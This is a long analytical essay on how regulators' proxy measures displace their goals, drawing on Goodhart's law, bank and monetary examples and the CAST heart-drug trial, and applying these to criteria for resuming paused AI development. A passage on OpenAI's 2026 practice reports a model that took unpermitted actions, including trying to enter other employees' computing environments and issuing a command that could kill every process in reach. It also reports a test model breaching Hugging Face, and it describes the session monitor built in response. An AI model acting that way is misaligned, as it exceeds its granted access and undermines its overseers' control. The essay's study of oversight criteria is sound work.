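# Surrogate endpoints, bank capital ratios and nuclear compliance as precedents for AI resumption criteria

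## What happens when a regulator's measure takes the place of its goal?

Regulators of drugs, banks and nuclear plants adopted substitute measures because they could not observe what they cared about in time to act on it. Drug regulators use surrogate endpoints, such as scan results, in place of patient survival. Bank regulators use risk-weighted capital ratios in place of solvency, and nuclear regulators use compliance with rules to judge the risk of future accidents. If governments or companies ever pause the development of the most advanced AI systems, whoever decides when work may restart will probably need a substitute measure too.

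The *outcome* is what the regulator ultimately cares about, and a *proxy* is something measurable that the regulator uses in its place. *Metric displacement* happens when meeting the proxy replaces achieving the outcome as the working goal, for the regulated firm and sometimes for the regulator as well. A proxy can be inaccurate without any displacement, which starts when people aim for the proxy itself.

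Regulators still have decent reasons to use proxies. Some outcomes take a long time to observe. Finding out whether a drug for a slow disease prolongs life may require following thousands of patients for years, which is expensive. Other outcomes are rare. If a nuclear plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident each year, it has a 99.8% chance of running for twenty years without one. A plant ten times as dangerous has a 98% chance, so a clean record barely distinguishes the two.

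A measure also helps in disputes, because an official who refuses a licence has to defend the refusal, and a number that both sides can check is easier to defend than a judgment. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) gives an example from the Vietnam War. Early estimates of enemy casualties were unverifiable and unbelievably large, so the US military sensibly substituted a more conservative figure, the count of bodies left on the battlefield. Commanders then began to judge individual units by this count, and having bodies to count became a goal alongside holding territory. Campbell, a social psychologist, traced the massacre at My Lai to that pressure, though the paper offers no separate evidence for so strong a claim.

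### Goodhart, Campbell and Merton

The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply as a manageable stand-in for inflation. Each tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the first-person account *Goodhart's law* (2018) recalls that the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the measures that central banks had targeted. That July, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure",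 comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

The original example is more complicated than the slogan. Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a Bank of England research paper, fitted equations to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to predict the next ten quarters. The equation for M3, a broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing deposits, underpredicted growth in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight of them by more than twice the equation's standard error. For M1, the narrow measure, only two of the ten errors were that large. Hacche mainly blamed the breakdown on a 1971 reform that scrapped ceilings on bank lending and ended the big banks' agreement on interest rates. Banks started competing for large deposits, and companies responded. Once Hacche added the interest rate on certificates of deposit (tradable receipts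 for such deposits) to the equations, the growth of M3 seemed easier to explain. The regularity could fail without anyone gaming a target, because the authorities had changed the banking system that the equation described.

Campbell's law, which is more about people, holds that the more heavily decision-makers rely on a quantitative social indicator, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. Campbell's police example shows both of these separate harms. Some US police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that they solved. One response was to leave complaints unrecorded until someone had solved them, which corrupted the rate. Another, which distorted the justice system, was to offer a captured burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to more unsolved burglaries,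 some of which the burglar had probably not committed.

Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal. He also noted that the US census and the cost-of-living index seemed relatively immune to distortion, and he wanted researchers to find out why. In Texarkana, where a school programme paid contractors for pupils' test gains, the contractors taught the answers to specific test items, but an outside evaluator caught them. Institutions can differ a lot in how well they withstand the pressure that the law describes.

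The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave an older account, one that involves neither numbers nor cheating, in his 1940 essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*. He argued that a bureaucracy works only if its officials follow rules reliably, so it trains them to care about the rules. Officials can then come to value a rule for its own sake and apply it even where it defeats its purpose, which Merton called displacement of goals. His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. US officials were doing their job when they held that Balchen did not qualify for citizenship, because the expedition had interrupted the five years of continuous residence that the law required. Metric displacement is the same process with a measurement in place of the rule.

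### Four ways for a proxy to fail

"Goodhart's law" now covers several different failures, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort into four types in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Their setup fits licensing rather well. A regulator cannot observe its true goal $G$, so it acts on a metric $M$ and permits anything that scores above a threshold $c$.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest kind. If the metric equals the goal plus random noise, picking the highest scorers selects for luck as well as quality. For example, if a restaurant serves you the best meal of your life, your second meal there will probably be a little worse.

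When a test is noisy, most of the candidates who pass can have a true quality below the pass mark. Suppose 1,000 candidates have true quality averaging 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and they take a test whose noise also has a standard deviation of 10 (both normally distributed). If the pass mark is 120, about 79 candidates pass. Their average score is 126, but their average true quality is only 113. Only about 23 of the 1,000 have a true quality above 120, and some of those fail. Fewer than one in five of the candidates who pass have a true quality above 120. Retakes make this worse. A candidate whose true quality is 110 has a 16% chance of passing once, but a 58% chance of passing at least one of five independent attempts.

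The test is still useful here, since the passers are well above average. The error is also predictable, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, treats this as the easiest form to correct. A regulator who knows how noisy the test is can discount the scores or raise the mark. In the example, a mark of about 135 would bring the passers' average true quality up to 120, but more than 99% of candidates would fail. Halving the noise and leaving the mark at 120 would bring the average nearly as high.

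This all depends on the noise rarely producing enormous errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model with other kinds of noise and finds that the effect is very weak when the noise is normal. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than huge true values, then among the top scores a higher score goes with a lower true value, and raising the pass mark would do harm. A regulator who has only seen ordinary scores may struggle to tell which case applies.

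*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. For example, a houseplant that benefits from some water will die if it is watered every hour. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the gauge was designed for. Calibrating it in ordinary weather would not reveal the error. Discounting for noise does not help, because the data that would reveal the problem lie outside the observed range.

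In *causal* Goodhart, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A parent who holds the thermometer under the cold tap gets a normal reading, but the child still has a fever. Few regulators are so crude, but subtler versions are fairly common. Two test scores may be correlated because both reflect general ability. A teacher who drills pupils in exam technique raises both scores, but each is then a worse guide to the other. The British money equations arguably belong here too, because the authorities' reform changed how banks and depositors behaved.

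*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. For example, a pupil who discovers that the examiner reuses old questions memorises the answers. The regulator may have created the motive by attaching a reward to the metric, as in the possibly invented story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. Or the other party may already have had its own purpose and use the regulator's metric to serve it. In either case, it can deliberately cause any of the other failures, for instance by looking for conditions in which the gauge gives a wrong reading.

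How much gaming distorts a measure depends on the cost of manipulation and the weight given to each input. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model this for a published scoring formula, of the kind a lender might use. In one version of their model, the cost of inflating an input rises with the square of the inflation, so doubling the input's weight doubles how much people inflate it and quadruples the resulting error in the score. If the statistician knows the costs and they are the same for everyone, subtracting the expected inflation from every score makes predictions accurate again. People still bear the cost of inflating their numbers, though, because anyone who stopped would look worse than they are. Related work that the paper discusses suggests that this correction is incomplete when manipulation costs differ between people, as they normally seem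 to.

### Effort moves to the measured task

So far the damage has been to the metric. A proxy can also do harm while remaining perfectly accurate, because time spent on it is time not spent on something else. The standard treatment is Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, whose running example is whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. The teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the test measures, and higher-order thinking, which by assumption nothing measures. Call the two efforts $t_1$ and $t_2$, and the reward for an extra unit of each $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. In the simplest case the teacher does not mind which task the hours go to, and the personal cost $C$ depends only on their total. A teacher who does some of both must then be getting the same return from each:

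$$\alpha_1 = \alpha_2 = C'(t_1 + t_2)$$

where $C'$ is the cost of one more unit of effort. If $\alpha_1$ were higher, every hour would go to basic skills. But the school cannot reward what it cannot measure, so $\alpha_2$ is zero, and the only way to keep any higher-order teaching is to set $\alpha_1$ to zero too. The best contract is a flat salary, even if the test measures basic skills without error.

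This result relies on people doing some work unprompted. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a worker enjoys the job up to a point, and that on a flat salary the worker will put in that much time and divide it as the employer asks. The result is also weaker when the two tasks are not perfect substitutes. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, rewarding the first encourages the second, and the case for test-based pay gets stronger. The main question about each proxy is therefore empirical: does work on what is measured help or crowd out work on the rest?

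Some evidence from business fits the model, though it is a weak test. Fast-food chains let franchisees keep at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of near-identical company-owned stores typically get no explicit incentive pay. The proposed explanation is that franchisees also own the store's long-term value, which is hard to measure, and so have a reason to protect it. The model also suggests remedies other than weaker rewards, such as restricting the activities that compete for attention, or giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people.

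Wages in the model rise with each unit of measured performance, whereas a firm gets a licence only if it reaches a threshold, and gains nothing extra by exceeding it. One would therefore expect a firm just short of the threshold to shift effort from everything else to what is measured, and a firm comfortably past it to have little incentive to do so.

### Pauses, triggers and resumption criteria

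A pause in frontier AI development is a halt to some or all work on systems at or beyond the current limit of capability, imposed by law, by agreement or by a company's own decision. The *trigger* is the finding or event that starts the pause, such as a test showing that a model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon. A *resumption criterion* is a condition that developers must meet before the paused work may continue. Its goal is that the resumed work does no grave harm, which nobody can observe until after the restart. The criterion will therefore have to be a proxy, perhaps a score on a safety test or an auditor's approval of the developer's procedures, and each failure described above has a counterpart here. A developer might submit version after version until one passes, like someone retaking a noisy exam. The test may be unreliable for a model more capable than any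 its designers could study, like the wind gauge in the storm. Training a model on the test can raise its score without changing its behaviour elsewhere. A company that loses money every week its project is idle also has a strong reason to put its best people on whatever the criterion measures.

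## What would a developer have to show to end a pause in AI development?

Plans for pausing AI development tend to be more specific about how a pause would start than about how it would end. Those that cover the ending variously require adequate safeguards, agreement among experts, a low estimate of risk, a waiting period, or security against theft. OpenAI paused and restarted parts of its work several times in 2026, so these proposals can now be compared with some actual practice.

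### Safeguards that someone judges adequate

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out a five-step scheme. Developers first test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, and holds back related research. Other developers hear of the failure and pause similar work. During the pause, the developer contains the model, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer. Work resumes once the model reaches a "safety threshold".

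Who decides whether a developer has shown enough to end a pause depends on the version of the scheme. If pausing is voluntary, each developer decides for itself. If developers have signed a contract with one another, they decide together. In the other two versions, a shared auditor or a regulator decides. Alaga and Schuett like the shared auditor and like the voluntary version least, partly because of Goodhart's law, since a developer that runs its own tests can, deliberately or not, run them so that its models stay below the danger threshold. They also expect developers that paused because of another developer's model to want to restart before that developer does.

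They suggest that the bar for resuming might be higher than the bar for pausing, with harder and more varied tests. A higher bar makes it harder to pass by retaking a noisy test. Suppose the noise again has a standard deviation of 10 points, and a score below 100 starts a pause. A model whose true level is 95 has a 31% chance of scoring above 100 on one retest and a 67% chance of doing so at least once in three. If the bar for resuming is 115, those chances fall to 2% and 7%. But the higher bar also holds back better models. One with a true level of 105 would pass a single retest only 16% of the time.

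Alaga and Schuett do not say what the tests would measure at either bar or which precautions would be adequate. They think that more research is needed and that whoever decides will probably need discretion.

### Agreement, waiting and estimated risk

The campaign group PauseAI would keep a pause in place until there is broad agreement that researchers understand the problem of building the paused systems safely. Applying this criterion would mean measuring expert opinion, perhaps through a survey. Somebody would have to choose the experts, the question and the share who must agree, and the result could depend heavily on each choice. In one survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% thought that developers should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. Agreeing with that general statement is much easier than agreeing on whether a particular model has such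 capabilities.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a developer should wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable new model to help improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. This delays one use of a model while other work continues, so it is not a full pause, but its end condition is unusually clear because the developer has to show only that enough days have passed.

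A fixed waiting period is hard to game, though a company may be able to avoid triggering it by improving its model in steps so small that no single one might count as "significantly" more capable than the last. The wait also gives testers time to find problems without requiring that they find none. If they find any, it is up to the agency to act.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much the wait would slow AI progress. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. Even if the rule covered every small improvement from January 2027, the group's model gives a median delay of about two months to the full automation of AI research, and a delay of about three and a half to five months to the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day wait, which would delay the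 same two milestones by about two and four weeks if the company kept it up. Anthropic also postponed one pretraining run (the first and usually longest stage of training) by six weeks while continuing its other research. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

One of the AI Futures Project's own proposals is a longer wait, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) presents a temporary pause as a stopgap until the government can set up something better. The Project's most ambitious idea is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to an existential catastrophe. The government would average their estimates, and the company would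 have to keep the average below a limit, for example 1% a month.

The 1% comes from an illustrative calculation. The group supposes that racing at full speed carries a 75% chance that AI systems irreversibly take over, and that regulation could cut this to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. Split between three companies, the 40% comes to roughly 1% each per month. (Three companies each running an independent 1% monthly risk for eighteen months would create a 42% chance of at least one takeover.) The group admits that 1% a month is enormously high. For comparison, it cites US aviation rules, which allow one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

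A risk ceiling is closer to the outcome than any other criterion here, but it is also the hardest to check. There are no past takeovers to check an assessor's estimates against, so an estimate of 0.5% when the true risk is 5% could go uncorrected until it is too late. The AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure assessors, and notes that an existing outside assessment by the evaluation organisation METR gives no numerical estimate of risk. By December 2026, the AI Futures Project had concluded that regulating through such assessments was not the right approach for now, and preferred to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

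People also disagree about whether to pause at all. Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. Lifland and colleagues want to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the US is serious about a deal. They do not think researchers are a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. But if negotiations failed and China raced ahead regardless, they would restart development whether or not the systems had become safer, as slowly as the US could manage without losing the race.

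### Fixed security levels

The most concrete standard available, from the US research institute RAND, covers only the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. It defines five security levels, ranging from keeping out amateurs at level 1 to withstanding the most capable states' top-priority operations at level 5. Because each level is defined by the strength of the attacker, an auditor can compare a company's defences with a list of measures and hire people to try to break in.

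RAND's security levels are much better defined than "adequate safeguards", but they do not cover the model's behaviour. A company could protect its weights perfectly and still have a model that deceives its users. The levels also do not specify which level a given model needs or who certifies that a company has reached it.

### What the companies' own rules require

Company safety frameworks put almost no numbers on the conditions for resuming development. They describe the capabilities that trigger action in more detail, but still mostly in words, so the complaint that they put numbers on the triggers but almost none on resuming is only partly accurate.

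Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has some of the clearest numbers. Anthropic would count its threshold for automating AI research as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It would also count the threshold as crossed if AI capabilities were improving at twice the previous rate, plausibly because of automation, and further acceleration seemed likely. The thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are described in words. The lower one is crossed if a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training.

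The policy has no comparable numbers for what a developer should do after passing one of these thresholds. Anthropic recommends that the developer make a "strong argument" that its systems will not lead to a catastrophe. For the more dangerous thresholds, this would probably mean security roughly in line with RAND's level 4, which is the closest the policy comes to a measurable requirement.

Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations unilaterally, but it commits to delaying its own work in two situations. In the first, it has or is about to have a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It would then wait until it could make the strong argument or no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can already make the strong argument, and Anthropic would wait until its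 own protections were at least as good as theirs. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated employee, make the final decision. The board and an oversight trust must approve it only if the company's case relies heavily on a comparison with the risks that other companies' AI already poses. In some cases outside reviewers must publish comments, but they cannot veto the decision. Anthropic also commissions an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its own procedures. That review explicitly excludes "substantive outcomes", so the company could pass it every year with a weak argument for safety.

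The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

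The company had been moving away from fixed tests for longer than that. In October 2024 it stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance, saying that its most accurate tests changed too often. It now considers a fixed list of controls for future models too rigid. That worry is reasonable, because a list written in 2023 would probably fit the models of 2026 badly, and a known test is easier to train for. But a vague standard is easier to interpret favorably, especially when the company applying it wants to resume.

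OpenAI's condition for resuming development is close to circular, because the company can resume once it has worked out what safeguards it would need. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a model with "Critical" capability, even during development. If the model has Critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

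This became a practical matter in 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September) designated a model as Critical for the first time. The company judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two weeks earlier, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching these levels.

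Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar gap. The company uses RAND's levels for security, and otherwise asks whether safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, without defining "acceptable". OpenAI has since proposed industry-wide limits based on tests, including one of how well a model predicts text. It has not decided where to set the limits or how a developer would get past one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

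### How OpenAI has restarted its own work

The best-documented decision to resume appears in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). OpenAI had paused internal use of a new model designed to work alone for long periods because it took actions without permission. The company turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it.

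To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed "a small set" of the internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI reported that the cases they missed "were all judged to be low-severity". The company then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

OpenAI did not say how many replays there were, what share of misbehaviour the monitor caught, or what share would have been enough. It also did not name the judges, who were presumably its own staff. Some of the "low-severity" ratings are debatable. In one case, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing environments, and failed. In another, it issued a command that could have shut down every process within its reach, but the command timed out. OpenAI might have rated these cases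 differently if the actions had succeeded.

The replay also covered only the kinds of failure OpenAI already knew about. The company acknowledged that the model might not repeat its old behaviour, which makes a handful of replays harder to interpret.

Critics objected that OpenAI had published no standard beforehand, so outsiders had nothing to compare the result with. The objection seems right, although the stakes were lower than they would be at the end of an industry-wide pause. OpenAI restored access to a limited group, kept monitoring, and could have withdrawn access again. It also chose to describe the episode in some detail, including the misses.

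A day later OpenAI disclosed that another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI had deliberately left its deployment safeguards off for the test. The replay's results could not show that work outside the monitor's coverage was safe.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) described a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI used two different criteria for restarting. Many smaller jobs stayed paused until engineers had moved them to environments that met new security requirements, such as stronger isolation from the internet. An auditor could check most of that. The largest planned training run stayed on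 hold until the company had "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI did not say how much more evidence it needed, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* noted that the company had given no date for that run.

In the same document, OpenAI gives staff 30 minutes to establish that a highest-level alert from the monitoring system is a false alarm. If they don't, it expects them to pause the activity. There is no matching rule for when they may restart it.

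The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after another security incident. Work resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that the company announced the restart on 23 October and said it had tightened its controls and barred internet access during such training.

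Three days before the restart, OpenAI had published guidelines for such decisions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, though OpenAI called that an aspiration. Bu (2026) describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior reviewers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then each have a veto.

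This is an improvement on July because it is now clear who has to agree, and someone has the job of disagreeing. However, everyone with a veto still works for OpenAI, and the guidelines set no numerical threshold for how strong the evidence must be.

Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. In November, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training to release. The shelving stopped a release and did not pause development, but it raises the same question about what changed between the failure and the pass. By OpenAI's account, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the model released before the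 one that failed. OpenAI may well have fixed the fault, but it is difficult for outsiders to tell without knowing the pass mark, or how many versions the company tested before one met it.

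## How can a drug improve a surrogate endpoint and harm the patient?

Even if OpenAI published its pass mark, outsiders would still need to know whether models that meet it are safer in use. Doctors face a similar question whenever a drug improves a test result. In a trial in the late 1980s, two heart drugs suppressed abnormal heartbeats, as intended, but more than doubled the death rate.

The heartbeats were a *surrogate endpoint*, meaning a laboratory value, scan or other sign that a drug trial uses in place of how patients feel, function or survive. Trials use surrogates mainly to save time. In early HER2-positive breast cancer, which is driven by a growth protein, it takes about 13 years for 20% of patients to die, but only about six for 20% to relapse or die (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022, *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*). A trial that counts relapses as well as deaths could finish in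 about half the time.

Surrogates also make trials smaller and cheaper. *Clinical trial simulation of antiviral drugs* explains that AIDS and deaths accumulate slowly among people with HIV, but researchers can measure the virus in every participant's blood. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a table of more than 200 surrogates that it has accepted or would accept. Some qualify only for accelerated approval, which requires the company to confirm the benefit later. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* criticizes the table for omitting the strength of the evidence behind each surrogate.

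### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many heart attack survivors have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and these survivors have a higher risk of sudden death. Some drugs could suppress the extra beats, so they seemed likely to prevent some of the deaths. Nobody knew whether they did, but doctors prescribed drugs of this kind off label, meaning for a use the regulator had not approved, to hundreds of thousands of patients a year (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020, *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*).

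The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. It enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). They had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Before randomising anyone, the investigators tried up to three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) on each patient and used a portable monitor to check whether the extra beats went away. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) records that 2,309 patients entered this stage and that the drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%). The investigators then randomly assigned only those 1,727 to an active drug or a placebo.

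This was a favourable test of the theory, because if suppressing extra beats saves lives, the benefit should appear in people whose extra beats the drugs can suppress. The comparison was also fair, because the placebo group had passed the same screening. Patients whose hearts respond readily to a drug may already be healthier, so comparing them with patients who did not respond could have made a useless drug look effective.

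The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial in April 1989. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about 48 extra deaths per 1,000 patients treated (95% confidence interval roughly 25 to 72). DeMets and colleagues write that the drugs tripled the death rate, which slightly overstates the final ratio of 2.4.

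The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from arrhythmia, an abnormal heart rhythm, but 43 patients on the drugs died of arrhythmia, compared with 16 on placebo. Another 17 patients on the drugs died of other heart problems, many of them from shock after another heart attack, compared with 5 on placebo. Non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in the two groups, so a doctor watching for side effects would have had very little warning. The doctor would have seen the extra beats disappear and about one patient in twelve die, apparently of heart disease, and would have needed a placebo group to detect the harm.

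If the off-label patients faced the same extra risk as the people in the trial, there were about 4,800 additional deaths per 100,000 of them in ten months, though many probably differed from the trial patients. This looks like metric displacement without gaming. Suppressing extra heartbeats had become the goal in practice, and the doctors who pursued it presumably believed they were saving lives.

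The investigators continued with moricizine but changed the design. In the original trial, patients took the drugs before randomisation, so deaths during that first exposure were not included in the comparison with placebo. The new trial, CAST-II, used a placebo from the start and enrolled people at higher risk. The investigators stopped it early as well, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), because too many patients on moricizine died of heart problems in their first two weeks on the drug and the trial had little chance of showing a long-term benefit. The original design would have missed at least some of those early deaths.

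### What a surrogate has to capture

The best-known definition of a valid surrogate appeared in a statistics journal in the same month that the investigators stopped encainide and flecainide. Earlier definitions had mostly required a measure that correlated well with the outcome. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed the stricter requirement that a test of whether treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate also be a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the outcome.

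To turn this into something that researchers can check, let $T$ be the time at which the outcome (say, death) occurs, $Z$ the treatment that a patient receives, and $S(t)$ the history of the patient's surrogate up to time $t$. Write $\lambda_T$ for the death rate at time $t$ among patients who are still alive. Prentice's main criterion is

$$\lambda_T(t \mid S(t), Z) = \lambda_T(t \mid S(t))$$

This means that once you know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment they received doesn't improve your estimate of their risk of death. The surrogate must also predict the outcome to some extent, because otherwise a useless measurement could pass.

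CAST violated this criterion. The drugs reduced extra heartbeats, and patients with fewer extra beats had a lower risk of death. If the number of extra beats had captured the drugs' whole effect on that risk, fewer patients on the drugs should have died. More of them died, so whether a patient received the drugs must have helped predict death even after accounting for the number of extra beats.

Whether a measure qualifies as a surrogate depends on the treatments being compared. Prentice suggests that blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare two drugs for high blood pressure, but is unlikely to be one when they compare two drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a record of how much people smoke could help compare two educational programmes against lung cancer, but it would not help evaluate a pill meant to prevent lung cancer in people who keep smoking.

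The criterion is hard to meet even when the surrogate is closely related to the outcome. One of Prentice's examples compares breast screening programmes by counting cases of advanced cancer instead of waiting for deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without advanced cancer have almost no risk of dying from the disease. It also has to be narrow enough that women with advanced cancer face the same risk whether or not they went to screening. Changing the definition to meet one requirement makes the other harder to meet.

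It is also very hard to confirm that a surrogate meets the criterion. Researchers would have to show that the treatment has no remaining effect once they account for the surrogate, and a trial that finds no remaining effect may be too small to detect one. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) points out that randomisation does not fully solve the problem, because the surrogate is measured after treatment begins. For example, a patient with few extra beats on placebo may have a fairly healthy heart, while a patient with few extra beats on a drug may have a damaged heart whose extra beats the drug has suppressed. Comparing the two would mix up the drug's effect with the difference between their hearts. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for researchers,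 describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but "of limited usefulness in practice".

### Why correlation is not enough

When breast cancer patients receive drugs before surgery, the surgeon sometimes finds no remaining tumour, which is called a pathological complete response. Buyse and colleagues describe an analysis of 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients, in which those with a complete response had less than half the rate of relapse, progression or death of those without one. But the trials in which a treatment produced many more complete responses were barely more likely to show better long-term results. Differences in the response rate accounted for only 3% of the variation between trials in the treatments' long-term effects.

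These two findings are compatible because a patient with a less aggressive cancer is more likely both to have a complete response and to live a long time. Response and survival are then correlated even if the response itself does nothing to prolong life. In that case, a patient's response helps predict that patient's survival but is little help in deciding which drug to approve.

In the most extreme cases, a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Criteria for surrogate end points* calls this the *surrogate paradox* and shows that it can occur even when a surrogate satisfies several of the formal criteria that statisticians had proposed.

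A direct harmful effect is the simplest way to get there. Suppose that extra heartbeats really are dangerous, and that a drug suppresses them in most patients but also damages the heart in some other way, which adds four percentage points to everyone's risk of death. Here is what could happen in a hypothetical trial with 1,000 patients in each group:

| | Few extra beats | Many extra beats | All patients |
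|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 4 of 200 die (2%) | 40 of 800 die (5%) | 44 of 1,000 die (4.4%) |
| Drug | 48 of 800 die (6%) | 18 of 200 die (9%) | 66 of 1,000 die (6.6%) |

In both the placebo and drug groups, patients with few extra beats are less likely to die. The drug moves 600 patients into the column for few extra beats, which on its own would cut deaths from 44 to 26. But the drug's added risk causes 40 more deaths, raising the total to 66. Prentice's criterion fails in both columns; for example, a patient with few extra beats has a 2% risk of death on placebo and a 6% risk on the drug. Someone who looked only at the heartbeats, or only at how heartbeats relate to deaths, would approve this drug.

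The paradox can also arise because something else causes both the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose that severe infections cause both high fevers and deaths, and that fever helps the body fight the infection. Patients with higher fevers will die more often because their infections are worse, but a drug that lowers the fever will cause some deaths. In a milder version, the surrogate has no effect on the outcome. If scarred heart muscle caused both the extra beats and the sudden deaths, suppressing the beats would leave the scar in place. The drug would do no good, so even a small side effect would make it harmful overall.

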